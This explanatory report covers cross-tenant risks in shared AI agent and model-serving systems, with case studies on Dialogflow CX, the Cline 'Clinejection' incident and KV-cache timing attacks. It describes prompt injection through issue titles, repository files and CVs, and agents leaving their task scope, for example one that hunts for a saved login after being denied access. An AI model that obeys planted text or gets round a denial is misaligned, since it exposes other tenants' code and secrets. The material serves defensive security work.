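# Cross-tenant risks in shared multi-model and AI agent systems, and the controls proposed for them

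## What tenants share, and what agents change

A cross-tenant risk is the risk that one party's data, secrets or instructions reach another party through a computer system they share. Such systems are common because they save money. A company that serves all its customers from one pool of machines needs less hardware and has only one installation to maintain. Engineers call this arrangement multi-tenancy, and they have had decades to learn how to keep the parties apart. Many of these systems now also run AI agents and send work to language models from several companies, and only some of the old methods of separation still work under these conditions.

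A tenant is a customer, or a team or project inside one organisation, whose data and permissions must stay separate from those of others on the same system. *Multi-tenancy*, part of the documentation for Kubernetes (a widely used open-source system that runs software across many machines), gives no single definition of "tenant" because the meaning depends on whether a company's own teams or a vendor's customers share the machines.

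### One request through a shared service

A hypothetical company sells a coding agent as a service. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call, and with what arguments, to carry out a task. The company has two customers, a bank and a retailer. It uses three models, two rented from outside providers and a smaller one on its own servers, and does all its work on one pool of machines. This set-up is ordinary. GitHub's Copilot coding assistant offers many models, and OpenAI's run both on OpenAI's servers and on GitHub's part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. In Cloud Native Now's *The New Multi-Tenant Challenge*, an engineer describes building almost the same product as the hypothetical company's, an agent that copies a customer's repository, finds a bug and proposes a fix. The engineer feared, among other things, that one customer's agent would take another customer's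 source code.

A developer in the bank's payments team asks the agent to find out why a form rejects valid card numbers. The request reaches a web application, which checks who the developer is. The bank and the retailer already share this application and the directory that records who may access what.

The next component is the model gateway, a service that passes requests to several models or providers and usually holds the keys for all of them. Kubernetes' *Announcing the AI Gateway Working Group* (2026) lists managed access to outside AI services and switching between providers when one fails among the uses of such gateways. Each key is a secret, a value that grants access, such as an API key, token or password. Unless the coding company opens separate accounts, both customers' requests use the same keys, and the model provider records them as coming from one customer.

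That matters at the model itself, where servers often cache text they have already processed to avoid repeating the work. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, different organisations never share a cache, even when their prompts are identical. On Anthropic's own API and two other platforms, workspaces within an organisation also have separate caches, but on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, caches are separated only by organisation. The bank and the retailer are both inside the coding company's single organisation, so the separation between organisations doesn't apply to them. Giving each its own workspace would separate their caches, but only on the platforms that separate caches by workspace.

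The model answers with a tool call, a request that other software executes, such as a database query or a shell command. Many services handle these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server advertise tools to an agent and run them. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024, and its main software kits now get close to half a billion downloads a month. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in a call. The server publishes a list of tools, each with a name and a schema for its arguments. The agent's software selects a tool and fills in the arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which is added to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The two customers share the tool server and often the database or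 search index behind it.

In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a version without sessions, so that any copy of a server can handle any request. Each request now carries the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can use to allow or refuse the call. The arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can detect a call to a search tool but not whose records the agent is trying to search.

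To test its fix, the agent must run code on a runner, which is the machine, virtual machine or container that executes an automated job or an agent's code. The bank's and the retailer's jobs use the same pool of runners, either one after another or at the same time. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so they isolate jobs less well than virtual machines do. GitHub recommends its own hosted runners, where each agent session gets a fresh virtual machine, and advises companies that supply their own to use ephemeral runners, which last for a single job. The agent's code can reach whatever the runner holds. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that this includes the environment's files, credentials and network, and that a secret from a well-guarded store is exposed again once someone injects it into the environment.

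Every component writes to a log, which may be the most complete copy of the data the system handles. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises operators in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to record enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. In a shared log store, full records would put the bank's source code next to the retailer's, along with any passwords printed in error messages.

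### Three boundaries

The bank has a payments team and a fraud team, and several payments developers work on the same repository. Something can therefore cross between the bank and another tenant, between the two teams, or between developers on the same team. Incident reports often merge these three cases.

| Boundary | What it separates | A crossing in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer boundary | Organisations that buy the same service | The retailer's agent returns the bank's code |
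| Team boundary | Teams, projects or agents within one customer's account | The payments team's agent reads the fraud team's case files |
| Job boundary | Jobs or users of a single project | A file from one developer's job alters a colleague's next job |

The distinction matters because the parties trust each other to different degrees. According to Kubernetes, teams in one company usually have some mutual trust and their programs often need to communicate, whereas a vendor has to isolate its customers strongly. Sharing between jobs may even be intentional. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* says that its Codex coding agent caches the state of a prepared container for up to 12 hours and, for business customers, shares that cache among all users with access to the environment. Other companies would have no reason to worry about this arrangement, but a developer might if a colleague ran a faulty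 setup script.

To the model provider, the bank and the retailer look like two projects in one account, so a leak between them would look like a problem between teams, even though for the bank it is a leak to another company. Leaks should therefore be classified by whose data was mixed rather than by account structure. Under that rule, several well-known agent incidents don't count as cross-customer.

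### What agents change

An agent's runner may execute code that a model produced seconds earlier, from a prompt and a repository that the operator has never seen, whereas an ordinary runner executes code that somebody wrote beforehand and had the chance to review. The engineer in Cloud Native Now therefore treats the workload itself as part of the threat, but the resulting design uses only old controls, namely separate containers, a list of permitted network destinations, and a file system limited to one repository.

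With an agent, the caller's choices are also no longer fixed. A conventional service lets a program name the tenant whose data it wants, then checks that the program's user has the right to that tenant. Baig and colleagues point out that this assumes the program's source code determines which tenant it names, so an attacker has to change the code or steal a credential to alter the choice. An agent's arguments are model output, drawn from a probability distribution that depends on everything in the context. They call an agent with wide authority and this weakness a "stochastic deputy".

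Data can also act as instructions. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application. Databases once had a similar problem called SQL injection, where text typed into a form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model can't enforce that separation because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

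These changes bear on each of the five risks that recur wherever tenants share agents:

- **Runner contamination** becomes likelier when unreviewed code runs on a machine that the next job may inherit.
- **Secret leakage** becomes easier because a credential within reach of the agent's shell is also within reach of anyone who can plant text in what the agent reads.
- **Output injection** arises because one model's answer, handed to another model, is more text that may act as an instruction.
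- **Non-deterministic behaviour** weakens testing: a thousand correct runs limit how often an agent is likely to pick the wrong tenant, without ruling it out.
- **Audit gaps** open when a log entry under the developer's name does not show whether the developer, the model or a planted sentence determined the action.

### New failures and amplified ones

A failure is new if it would not exist were every caller an ordinary program. Otherwise, agents have amplified an old failure. Much writing on agents misses this distinction and presents every incident as unprecedented.

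Suppose the retailer's job leaves a file on a runner and the bank's next job executes it. Two conventional build scripts could produce the same result, so agents amplify an existing risk here. In a second case, a bank employee has legitimate access to both the payments and the fraud projects, and a sentence in a bug report leads the agent to fetch fraud files during a payments task. The service checks the employee's rights correctly and returns the files. A conventional client would not have requested them, because its code fixes the project name. This failure is new, although it belongs to an old class that security engineers call the confused deputy, in which an outsider gets a privileged program to use its authority on the outsider's behalf.

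NIST, the US standards agency, draws a similar line in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It sets aside risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in authentication, and asks about those that come from the model. One of these is that an uncompromised model may cause harm by pursuing the wrong objective, with no attacker present. The older risks that agents amplify can still be serious. An old fault can do more damage than a new one if exploiting it used to take a skilled attacker and now takes only a paragraph in a README file.

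### The argument from excess privilege

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, May 2026) argues that many of the risks of cloud-hosted agents come from excess privilege rather than novel flaws. Goel, who works at Microsoft, describes an agent as having four components: a model, a set of tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the authority available to the agent. In this account, risk arises when that authority exceeds what the task needs and spreads through tool calls, particularly when untrusted text influences the calls. Goel sorts the resulting risks into six overlapping categories. Most of these count as amplified risks under the test used here, which is not Goel's.

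| Goel's category | What goes wrong | New or amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Capability–intent mismatch | The agent has a shell for a job that needs only file edits | Amplified |
| Ambient authority leakage | Credentials in the environment pass to every command the agent runs | Amplified |
| Indirect secret exposure | A secret escapes through a log or error message, not through the agent's answer | Amplified |
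| State persistence and propagation | A changed file or setting affects later work | Amplified |
| Prompt injection | Text in a repository overrides the agent's instructions | New |
| Composition and chaining | Tool calls that are harmless one by one do harm in sequence | Mixed: scripts chain actions too, but a programmer fixes the order |

Two of Goel's scenarios show how little an attacker may have to do. In one, an agent runs in a well-isolated container but can start a company's build pipeline, which runs with production credentials. The container's isolation is therefore a poor guide to what the agent can cause. In the other, an agent holds company-wide credentials, and an employee with no access to a repository asks it for the contents, so the team boundary fails without any planted text.

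Excess privilege was common before agents became widespread. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed, and a vendor's study that found identities in cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions. Agents inherit this excess privilege. With one common type of GitHub token, an agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of them with write access, in every repository its user can reach.

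Goel also ran a small experiment on an agent with five tools, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which is now several versions old. The agent faced each of four scenarios ten times without a defence and ten times with one, for 80 runs in all. Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the scope of its task.

| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded use of the shell | Shorter list of tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
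| Instructions planted in repository files | Content filter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Secrets in the environment | Removal of the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pipeline script that sends secrets out | Policy check | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Removing authority worked better than trying to recognise bad text with a filter, which fits the argument. The filter was also the slowest defence, with retries adding 3,219 seconds. But with only ten runs, finding no unsafe ones is still compatible with a true rate of about one in four, and the filter's improvement could be chance. The result of no unsafe runs was also close to guaranteed, because an agent cannot leak a secret that has been removed. No scenario included a second tenant, so the experiment measured secrets leaking out, not data crossing between tenants. Goel presents the figures as an illustration, not as an estimate of how common the risks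 are.

A larger problem with the claim about novelty is that Goel assumes the underlying infrastructure works as designed and leaves software vulnerabilities out of scope. The analysis can therefore show that excess privilege is enough to cause serious harm, but not what share of real incidents it accounts for compared with flaws in the software that keeps tenants apart.

Others have reached similar views. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats recent attacks on agents as ordinary computer security problems and argues that established principles should stop a large fraction of them, once researchers solve some hard problems in applying those principles. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five other agencies issued joint guidance on agents. TechInformed lists five risk areas from the guidance, starting with privilege. The responses to NIST's request for information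 differ from these views, at least in part. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents present novel threats, and that the old principles remain relevant but need adapting.

Excess privilege determines how far a failure can spread. The standard remedy is least privilege, a half-century-old principle that each program should get only the permissions its job requires. Agents make it harder to work out what the job requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent has no fixed program to write a policy for and no developer to write it, only a user who types a task and may know nothing about security. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them broad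 tools and credentials at the outset. An agent can instead start with narrow permissions and ask the user to approve each extension, but users who want the work done tend to approve too much.

Even a careful list of permissions can miss a way to reach sensitive data. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes agents that cannot read such data but can approve another agent's access to it. If the bank's payments agent could approve access to the fraud team's files, a reviewer who checked its permissions one by one would find no right to read those files.

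## Contamination between jobs on shared runners

Two jobs can affect each other even when neither has permission to access the other's data. If a retailer's job runs on a machine and a bank's job then runs on the same machine, the bank's job starts with whatever the retailer's job wrote, started or changed there. This risk existed before agents, but they increase it by running unreviewed code.

### What a job leaves behind

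An agent that fixes a bug copies a repository, downloads packages, starts a test server, logs in to other services and may install a tool. Everything this leaves behind is still on the runner when the next job starts, unless someone removes it.

| What remains | How the next job picks it up | What can cross |
|---|---|---|
| Files in working, temporary or home folders | The job reads them, or a build script includes them | The earlier tenant's code and data, or altered settings |
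| Background processes | They keep running and can watch the new job | The later tenant's code and secrets |
| Cached packages | The job loads the stored copy instead of downloading a new one | Code that the earlier job chose |
| Credentials | A command-line tool finds a saved login and uses it | The earlier tenant's authority |
| Altered tools | The job calls a compiler or package manager that the earlier job replaced | Everything the tool handles |

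A job can leave behind files that the next tenant's job might read, exposing the first tenant's data. It can also leave a background process running or alter a tool, either of which can expose the next tenant's source code and secrets as they pass through it. Many operators delete the working folder between jobs. This helps with leftover files, but it doesn't stop background processes or repair altered tools, which are stored elsewhere on the disk.

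Saved logins are a particular worry with agents. An ordinary script uses the login its author specified, but an agent that gets an "access denied" error may search the machine for another way to finish its task, and a retailer's working login would give it one.

The risk of contamination depends on who runs the machines. Companies that use GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, can use GitHub's runners or supply their own, which GitHub calls self-hosted. If a company registers a self-hosted runner for its whole organisation, GitHub may send that runner jobs from many repositories, and malicious code from any one of them can permanently take over the machine and affect all the others. The company can reduce the damage by sorting its runners into groups and deciding which repositories may use each group, so that the bank's payments and fraud teams, for example, never share a machine.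 Self-hosted runners are rarely a good idea for public repositories, because any user can propose a change to the code and may get it to run.

### The life of an ephemeral runner

An ephemeral runner removes a job's leftovers by destroying the machine afterwards. The process has six stages, each of which can fail in its own way: the operator creates the machine, registers it for one job, delivers the inputs, lets the job run, destroys the machine and verifies that it is gone.

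The operator creates the runner from an image, a saved copy of a disk with an operating system and tools on it. Whatever is in the image reaches every tenant, so no tenant's job should be able to change it. Operators can easily break this rule when they save a prepared environment to make later jobs start faster. OpenAI's Codex agent, for instance, reuses container states up to 12 hours old, so a new runner can start from an old state.

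According to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*, GitHub assigns only one job to an ephemeral runner and then removes it from the list of runners that can receive jobs. GitHub recommends ephemeral runners to companies that add and remove machines as demand changes. It advises against persistent runners for this because it can't always guarantee that they won't receive a new job while shutting down. For the same reason, destroying a persistent runner after each job may be too late, because a second job may already have started there and could read secrets that the first one passed on its command line.

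The program that registers runners also needs a powerful credential. For an organisation's runners, GitHub requires either an access token with administrative rights over the organisation or an app with permission to manage its self-hosted runners. If that credential is stored on a runner, a job could find it and use it to register its own machines. The program should therefore run somewhere that no tenant's code can reach.

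Next, the operator delivers the repository, the task and the credentials that the job needs. If these credentials give access to several tenants' data, a clean machine does not protect that data. This is the concern with execution roles, the sets of cloud permissions under which agents' code runs on services such as Amazon's AgentCore.

A job on an ephemeral runner has the environment to itself, but its steps can still interfere with one another. A malicious package that the agent installs early in the job can read a secret that arrives later, and can send data over the network before the machine is destroyed. The runner's short lifetime limits how long an attacker can stay, but a few minutes may be enough to copy a repository.

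Operators are more likely to accidentally skip destroying the runner than any other stage. GitHub removes an ephemeral runner's registration after one job but leaves the company to wipe the machine. If the company registers a new ephemeral runner on the same machine without wiping it, GitHub will treat the runner as new even though the last tenant's files are still on the disk.

The operator can verify that it has destroyed the machine by checking that the cloud provider no longer lists the machine or its disk. A more direct test of isolation is to have one job leave a harmless file and a background process, then check that the next job finds neither. The test should also cover every store that both jobs can write to, since a leftover may have moved there before the operator destroyed the machine.

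Ephemeral runners have drawbacks besides startup time. Their log files disappear with them, so GitHub advises companies to send the logs to external storage before using such runners in production, and that storage must also keep tenants separate. Runner software in an old container image may also update itself at every start. A company can turn off automatic updates, but it must then install each release within 30 days or GitHub will stop sending jobs to its runners. Each job also has to download packages that the previous one already had, so operators often give ephemeral runners a shared cache.

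### What different kinds of isolation still share

Short-lived runners protect jobs from contamination by earlier jobs. Jobs that run at the same time on one physical machine must be isolated from each other, and operators can choose from roughly four kinds of isolation.

| Isolation | What separates the jobs | What they still share | Start-up and running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | User accounts and file permissions | The kernel, the installed tools and usually the network | Milliseconds; almost no extra memory |
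| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network | The kernel | Usually under a second; little extra memory |
| User-space kernel | A program that handles most of the job's requests to the kernel | The kernel, through a much smaller set of requests | Close to a container's; slower for jobs that make many such requests |
| MicroVM | A kernel of its own on virtual hardware | The physical machine and the software that divides it | Usually a fraction of a second; memory for a whole kernel |

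The kernel controls every file and process on the machine, so code in one container that exploits a kernel flaw can reach all the other containers. A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that sits between the container and the real kernel. An attacker normally has to break out of that program first, then attack the real kernel through the few requests the program is allowed to make. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Amazon built Firecracker to run code from many customers in microVMs on the same hardware. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a microVM still has to get past the software that divides the physical machine. However, microVMs on the same machine still share a processor, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to infer one program's data from its effects on the processor's timing.

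For the coding company, a microVM is the natural choice for isolating the bank's jobs from the retailer's, because the two have no reason to trust each other and their agents run unreviewed code. Containers might be enough to separate two developers on the payments team. Providers make similar compromises. For example, GitHub's hosted runners are fresh virtual machines, except for the single-CPU ones, which run as containers on a shared virtual machine.

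These walls do not control what a job may send over the network. A separate filter usually does that, and researchers have found flaws in the filters of some agent sandboxes that let code reach destinations the operator meant to block. The walls also do not stop contamination through a writable file or cache that the operator has connected to both sides.

### The Dialogflow CX flaw

Google's Dialogflow CX is a service for building chatbots. Developers can add pieces of Python called Code Blocks to an agent, and Google runs them in containers it manages. *Rogue Agent*, published by the security company Varonis on 7 July 2026, describes how all agents with Code Blocks in one Google Cloud project shared an execution environment. One file in that environment held the code that ran every agent's Code Blocks, and any Code Block could overwrite it.

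Someone with permission to edit a single agent could therefore change what ran for all the others. The altered file could copy users' conversations with those agents and make the agents send messages that seemed to come from the model, such as a request to re-enter a password. The attacker could then restore the first agent's original settings and leave the altered file in place. Google's logs did not record the change to the file, and customers could not inspect the environment.

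Varonis also found that the same environment had open internet access even when a customer had set up Google's controls against data leaving the project, so an attacker could easily send stolen conversations out. Code running in the environment could also obtain access tokens for one of Google's own service accounts. That account had few privileges, but the tokens would have become more dangerous if Google had given it more.

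Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the flaw in June. Varonis tested it only in its own project and knows of no attack that used it. The Hacker News (2026) notes that an attacker would need edit rights on one of the agents, so the realistic attacker would be a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account.

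In the terms used for the bank and the retailer, this was a failure of the team boundary, since the flaw did not let one Google customer reach another's project. But if a company built chatbots for many clients and kept them all in one project, the flaw would have left each client's conversations open to the others.

A service that ran ordinary scripts in the same way would also have had this flaw, because it did not depend on a language model's behaviour. Giving each agent its own environment would have closed the route between them, and making the file system read-only would have protected the file. Customers could make neither change because the environment belonged to Google.

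### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with 5 million installs, according to its makers. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort and answer new issues, the bug reports and requests that users post on GitHub. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, so an attacker could use it for prompt injection.

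The setup of the agent's job should have limited what a successful injection could do. The job ran on an ephemeral machine and could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code and held no publishing keys. Separate jobs published test versions of Cline every night and together held the keys to npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and to two marketplaces for editor extensions.

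The agent's job and the nightly jobs shared a build cache, which stores downloaded packages so that later jobs need not fetch them again. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that any job on a branch can use that branch's cache. The agent's job and the nightly jobs all ran on the default branch, the main line of the code. The agent's job did not need the cache but could write to it. The job that released finished versions of Cline did not load packages from the cache, but the nightly jobs did, and they ran those packages in the same environment as the publishing keys.

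Jobs can't overwrite existing entries in GitHub's cache, which should have blocked this attack. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) found that GitHub had weakened this safeguard in November 2025, when it began discarding old entries sooner. Khan also tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository, and the agent followed the planted instruction every time.

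| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests a contaminated cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and starts replacing its keys |
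| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that stolen npm and marketplace keys still work, and Khan passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old keys |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | An unknown party uses the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version and then revokes the right token |

The revocation failed because Cline's staff deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. They checked their work on npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. Trying to use the exposed token would have revealed the mistake. Cline now requires staff to test the credential itself after they revoke it.

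The unauthorised release was live for about eight hours. Its program file was identical to the previous version's, and the only addition was an installation script that put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline considers this harmless. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) treats it as a greater concern because OpenClaw can run commands and read files, but also reports that the official advisory rates the incident as low severity. Cline checked every release since December and found no other unauthorised one.

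Marketplaces for editor extensions tie a publishing key to the publisher rather than to a single product, so an attacker who stole a key from a nightly job could also have released a new version of the main extension. Many developers' editors would have installed that version automatically, giving it access to their source code and passwords.

Nobody has shown how the attacker got the token. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed, whereas Khan calls the issue agent the most obvious route but leaves open whether the attacker used it. The failed nightly jobs are fairly good evidence that someone had contaminated the cache but little evidence of how that person got in, so the case is better evidence about shared caches than about prompt injection.

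The boundary between jobs in a single project failed. Most steps in the attack chain were already known. Snyk compares it to a 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software, in which attackers also got into the build process and published malicious packages, but used code rather than plain language. The agent would have made the attack easier to start, since an outsider needed only to write an issue.

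### What outlives the runner

Destroying the machines after every job would not have helped Cline, because the cache would have remained. Anything that persists after a runner is destroyed needs the same isolation as the runner. This includes caches, disk images, files that one job saves for another, log stores, an agent's stored memory and any credential that still works after the job ends. If the coding company wouldn't let the retailer's job run on the bank's machine, it shouldn't let that job write to a cache from which the bank's next job will load code.

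Khan recommended three fixes to Cline, each of which stops the attack at a different step. The first is to stop release jobs from loading a shared cache, which adds a few minutes to the build. Cline has done this for every job that handles publishing keys.

The second is to give the agent fewer tools. An agent that sorts issues needs to read files and post replies, but it doesn't need to edit files or use a shell. Cline went further and removed the agent, and says any successor will be read-only and have no shell. Without a shell or the ability to edit files, an agent that follows an injected instruction can't easily reach the cache. Its replies could still mislead people or programs that trust them, so its outputs need checks too.

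The third fix is to publish nightly test versions under a separate identity, with their own package name and keys. Someone who stole the nightly keys could then harm only users of the nightly version. Cline did not list this among its completed changes, though it was still reviewing its automation credentials.

Cline also replaced its long-lived npm token with short-lived credentials that GitHub issues for each publishing run. If it had done so earlier, the botched revocation would not have mattered, because the stolen credential would soon have expired. But a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, showed that short-lived credentials aren't enough if the release job still loads a contaminated cache.

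SLSA (2026), the project behind an industry specification for protecting software from tampering during build and distribution, analysed that attack, which didn't require an AI agent. An outsider proposed a change to the code, and a badly configured job ran it and let it write to the cache. The release job later loaded the contaminated packages, which took the short-lived credential from the runner's memory while it was still valid. The attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, and the malware went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from other companies.

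The malicious packages even came with valid provenance, a signed record of which repository and job had produced them. The record was accurate, since the genuine release job had run, with the attackers' code inside it. SLSA's specification has a rule against exactly this. SLSA (2025) released the current version, 1.2, in November 2025. It sorts build systems into levels, and at the third and highest level the SLSA rule on isolation has five parts:

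- A build must not be able to reach the platform's own secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- Builds that overlap in time must not be able to influence one another.
- A build must not be able to affect the environment of a later build, so each one needs a fresh environment.
- A build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The result has to be the same with or without the cache.
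- The platform must not open services that allow remote influence on a build, unless the provenance records every such interaction.

The rule applies even to builds within one tenant's project, which is where Cline and TanStack were exposed. Only the third part describes an ephemeral runner, and the fourth covers the cache, which an ephemeral runner leaves untouched. An agent platform could adopt the same rule by replacing "build" with "agent session". The specification allows influences that a build explicitly requests, so an agent could still load its own tenant's stored memory as a declared input.

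The highest level guarantees that a well-intentioned build runs without interference, but it doesn't stop a company from giving an agent shell access and text written by strangers. It also permits a build to call a self-hosted runner outside the platform's boundary, where the guarantee no longer holds. The provenance that npm supports by default reaches only the second level, which doesn't require isolation. Cline's packages now carry this provenance, so users can check which job built them, but they can't infer that nothing interfered with the job.

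On 26 June 2026, six weeks after the TanStack attack, GitHub made the default branch's cache read-only for any job that someone outside the project could have started (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This covers the kind of job that let the attackers into TanStack, and Cline's issue agent also fits the description. A few projects lose some speed because they now need a separate, trusted job to fill the cache. In the same month, GitHub also let companies restrict who can start jobs and which events can trigger them.

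The change is narrower than the SLSA rule. Jobs that outsiders can start can still read the cache, so GitHub warns against storing secrets there. Jobs that run on a schedule or after an accepted change can still write to it, because GitHub treats those triggers as trusted. A scheduled agent can therefore read text from strangers and still write to the cache. Cline's agent started whenever someone opened an issue. If it had instead read the day's new issues each night, it would still have write access today. A project with such an agent has to protect its releases itself, by running the agent in a different repository or by keeping the cache out of its release jobs.

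## Leakage and interference through shared model servers

An operator can destroy a runner after one job, but loading a fresh copy of a large language model for every request would be far too expensive. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes of GPU memory for the parameters alone. The GPU has to read those parameters each time it produces the next token (a word or part of one) of an answer, but when a server processes 50 requests together, one read serves all 50. Providers therefore run many tenants' requests through the same copy of a model.

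Tenants on a shared model server share stored results from earlier requests, the batches in which the GPU processes their prompts, and the GPU itself. A leak between them usually reveals less than a file left on a runner would, and often only a hint that someone else sent a certain text.

### The key-value cache

As a model reads a prompt, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, called the key and the value, and uses them when it processes later tokens. The key-value cache stores these numbers so that the server doesn't have to compute them again. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two requests that open with the same 2,000 tokens therefore produce the same numbers for that opening, and the server can reuse them up to the first difference.

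The coding company benefits a lot from this because its agent starts every request with the same instructions and tool definitions. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, keeps the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses as many whole blocks as match. The retailer never receives the bank's text or stored numbers through this reuse, but replies arrive faster, and anyone can measure how long a reply takes.

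*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the difference for a small model on an Nvidia A100 GPU. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the answer's first token arrived after 149.6 milliseconds when the server processed the whole prompt and after 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was cached. If the retailer sends an opening that only the bank is likely to use and gets the quick reply, it learns that the bank recently sent the same text.

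On a busy network, cached and uncached response times overlap. Suppose unrelated delays vary with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and an observer treats any reply faster than the midpoint, 91.2 milliseconds, as cached. A single measurement would be wrong about 28% of the time. Averaging n independent measurements divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, so four would cut the error rate to 12% and sixteen to 1%.

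Repeated measurements are rarely independent, though. Sending a text puts it in the cache, so the second reply may be quick whether or not the bank ever sent that text. This makes repetition much less effective for finding out whether the bank sent a particular sentence. It still works well for finding out whether a service shares its cache between customers, because a tester with two accounts can use new random text each time.

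### Recovering prompts in the laboratory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, avoided the timing problem by using the order in which replies came back. They attacked their own server, which ran Llama 2 13B on one A100 with SGLang, another open-source serving program. SGLang's scheduler gave priority to requests with a longer cached opening, so the order of replies showed which of the attacker's guesses matched another user's prompt. A second language model supplied the guesses, one token at a time.

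| What the attacker knew | Prompts recovered fully or partly | Average share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | 95% | 81% |
| The template, but not what the user filled in | 99% | 99% |
| The user's input, but not the template | 98% | 91% |

The success rates include partial recoveries, so they overstate how often the attack recovered a whole prompt. When the attacker knew nothing beforehand, the attack fully recovered only 56 of 180 irregular prompts from an online marketplace, and it took an average of 4,843 guesses per prompt. Knowing the template helped the attacker considerably. In one case, the attacker needed only 60 requests to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height from a form for calculating body mass index.

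The conditions also favoured the attacker, because only one simulated user was sending prompts when Wu and colleagues measured these rates. In a separate test, the attack recovered much shorter stretches of text once more than 200 users were active, because their requests pushed the target out of the cache. The team did not test a public cloud service, where an attacker's request may go to a different GPU from the victim's.

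Larger cache blocks make it harder to recover free text. With 16-token blocks, an attacker who knows nothing about a block has about 10^83 possibilities to try. Addagada points out that larger blocks do little to protect forms. If the attacker knows every word of a template except an account number, they need only one request to check whether a particular number is in the cache. Larger blocks therefore protect the bank's developers when they describe a bug in their own words, but do little for a service that inserts customer numbers into a fixed sentence.

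### An audit of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested live services without trying to read anyone's data. In September and October 2024 they sent prompts of 5,000 random letters to 17 providers. For each test they collected 250 response times for prompts they had just sent, in whole or in large part, and 250 for entirely new prompts. They first tested each provider as a single user, and checked whether different users or organisations shared the cache only if that test revealed caching. They reported caching only if the chance of seeing such a difference in response times without it was below one in 100 million.

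Tests detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them one customer's prompts could speed up another's. The seven included Microsoft Azure, Perplexity and OpenAI, although OpenAI shared its cache between customers only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. For the chat models tested, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the cache only within an organisation, as their documentation said.

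A negative result in this audit doesn't prove that a provider had no cache. DeepSeek's service reported cached tokens, yet its response times showed no detectable difference. A positive result shows that customers shared a cache, but not that one customer could read another's prompts through it. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts token by token but could not in practice. After they notified the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

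### Hiding the quick reply

An obvious defence is to delay each cached reply until it would have arrived without the cache. Users lose the faster replies, but the provider still saves GPU time. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that this saved time also reveals cache use. Common serving programs work in short steps and start each step as soon as the last one ends, so when one request skips part of its work, every request queued behind it finishes earlier. On an idle vLLM server, a request that skipped 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

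An attacker can therefore ignore the reply to a guess and watch its own other requests, which contain none of the text in question. One guess then gives many readings at once, so the attacker no longer has to repeat the guess, which would spoil the measurement.

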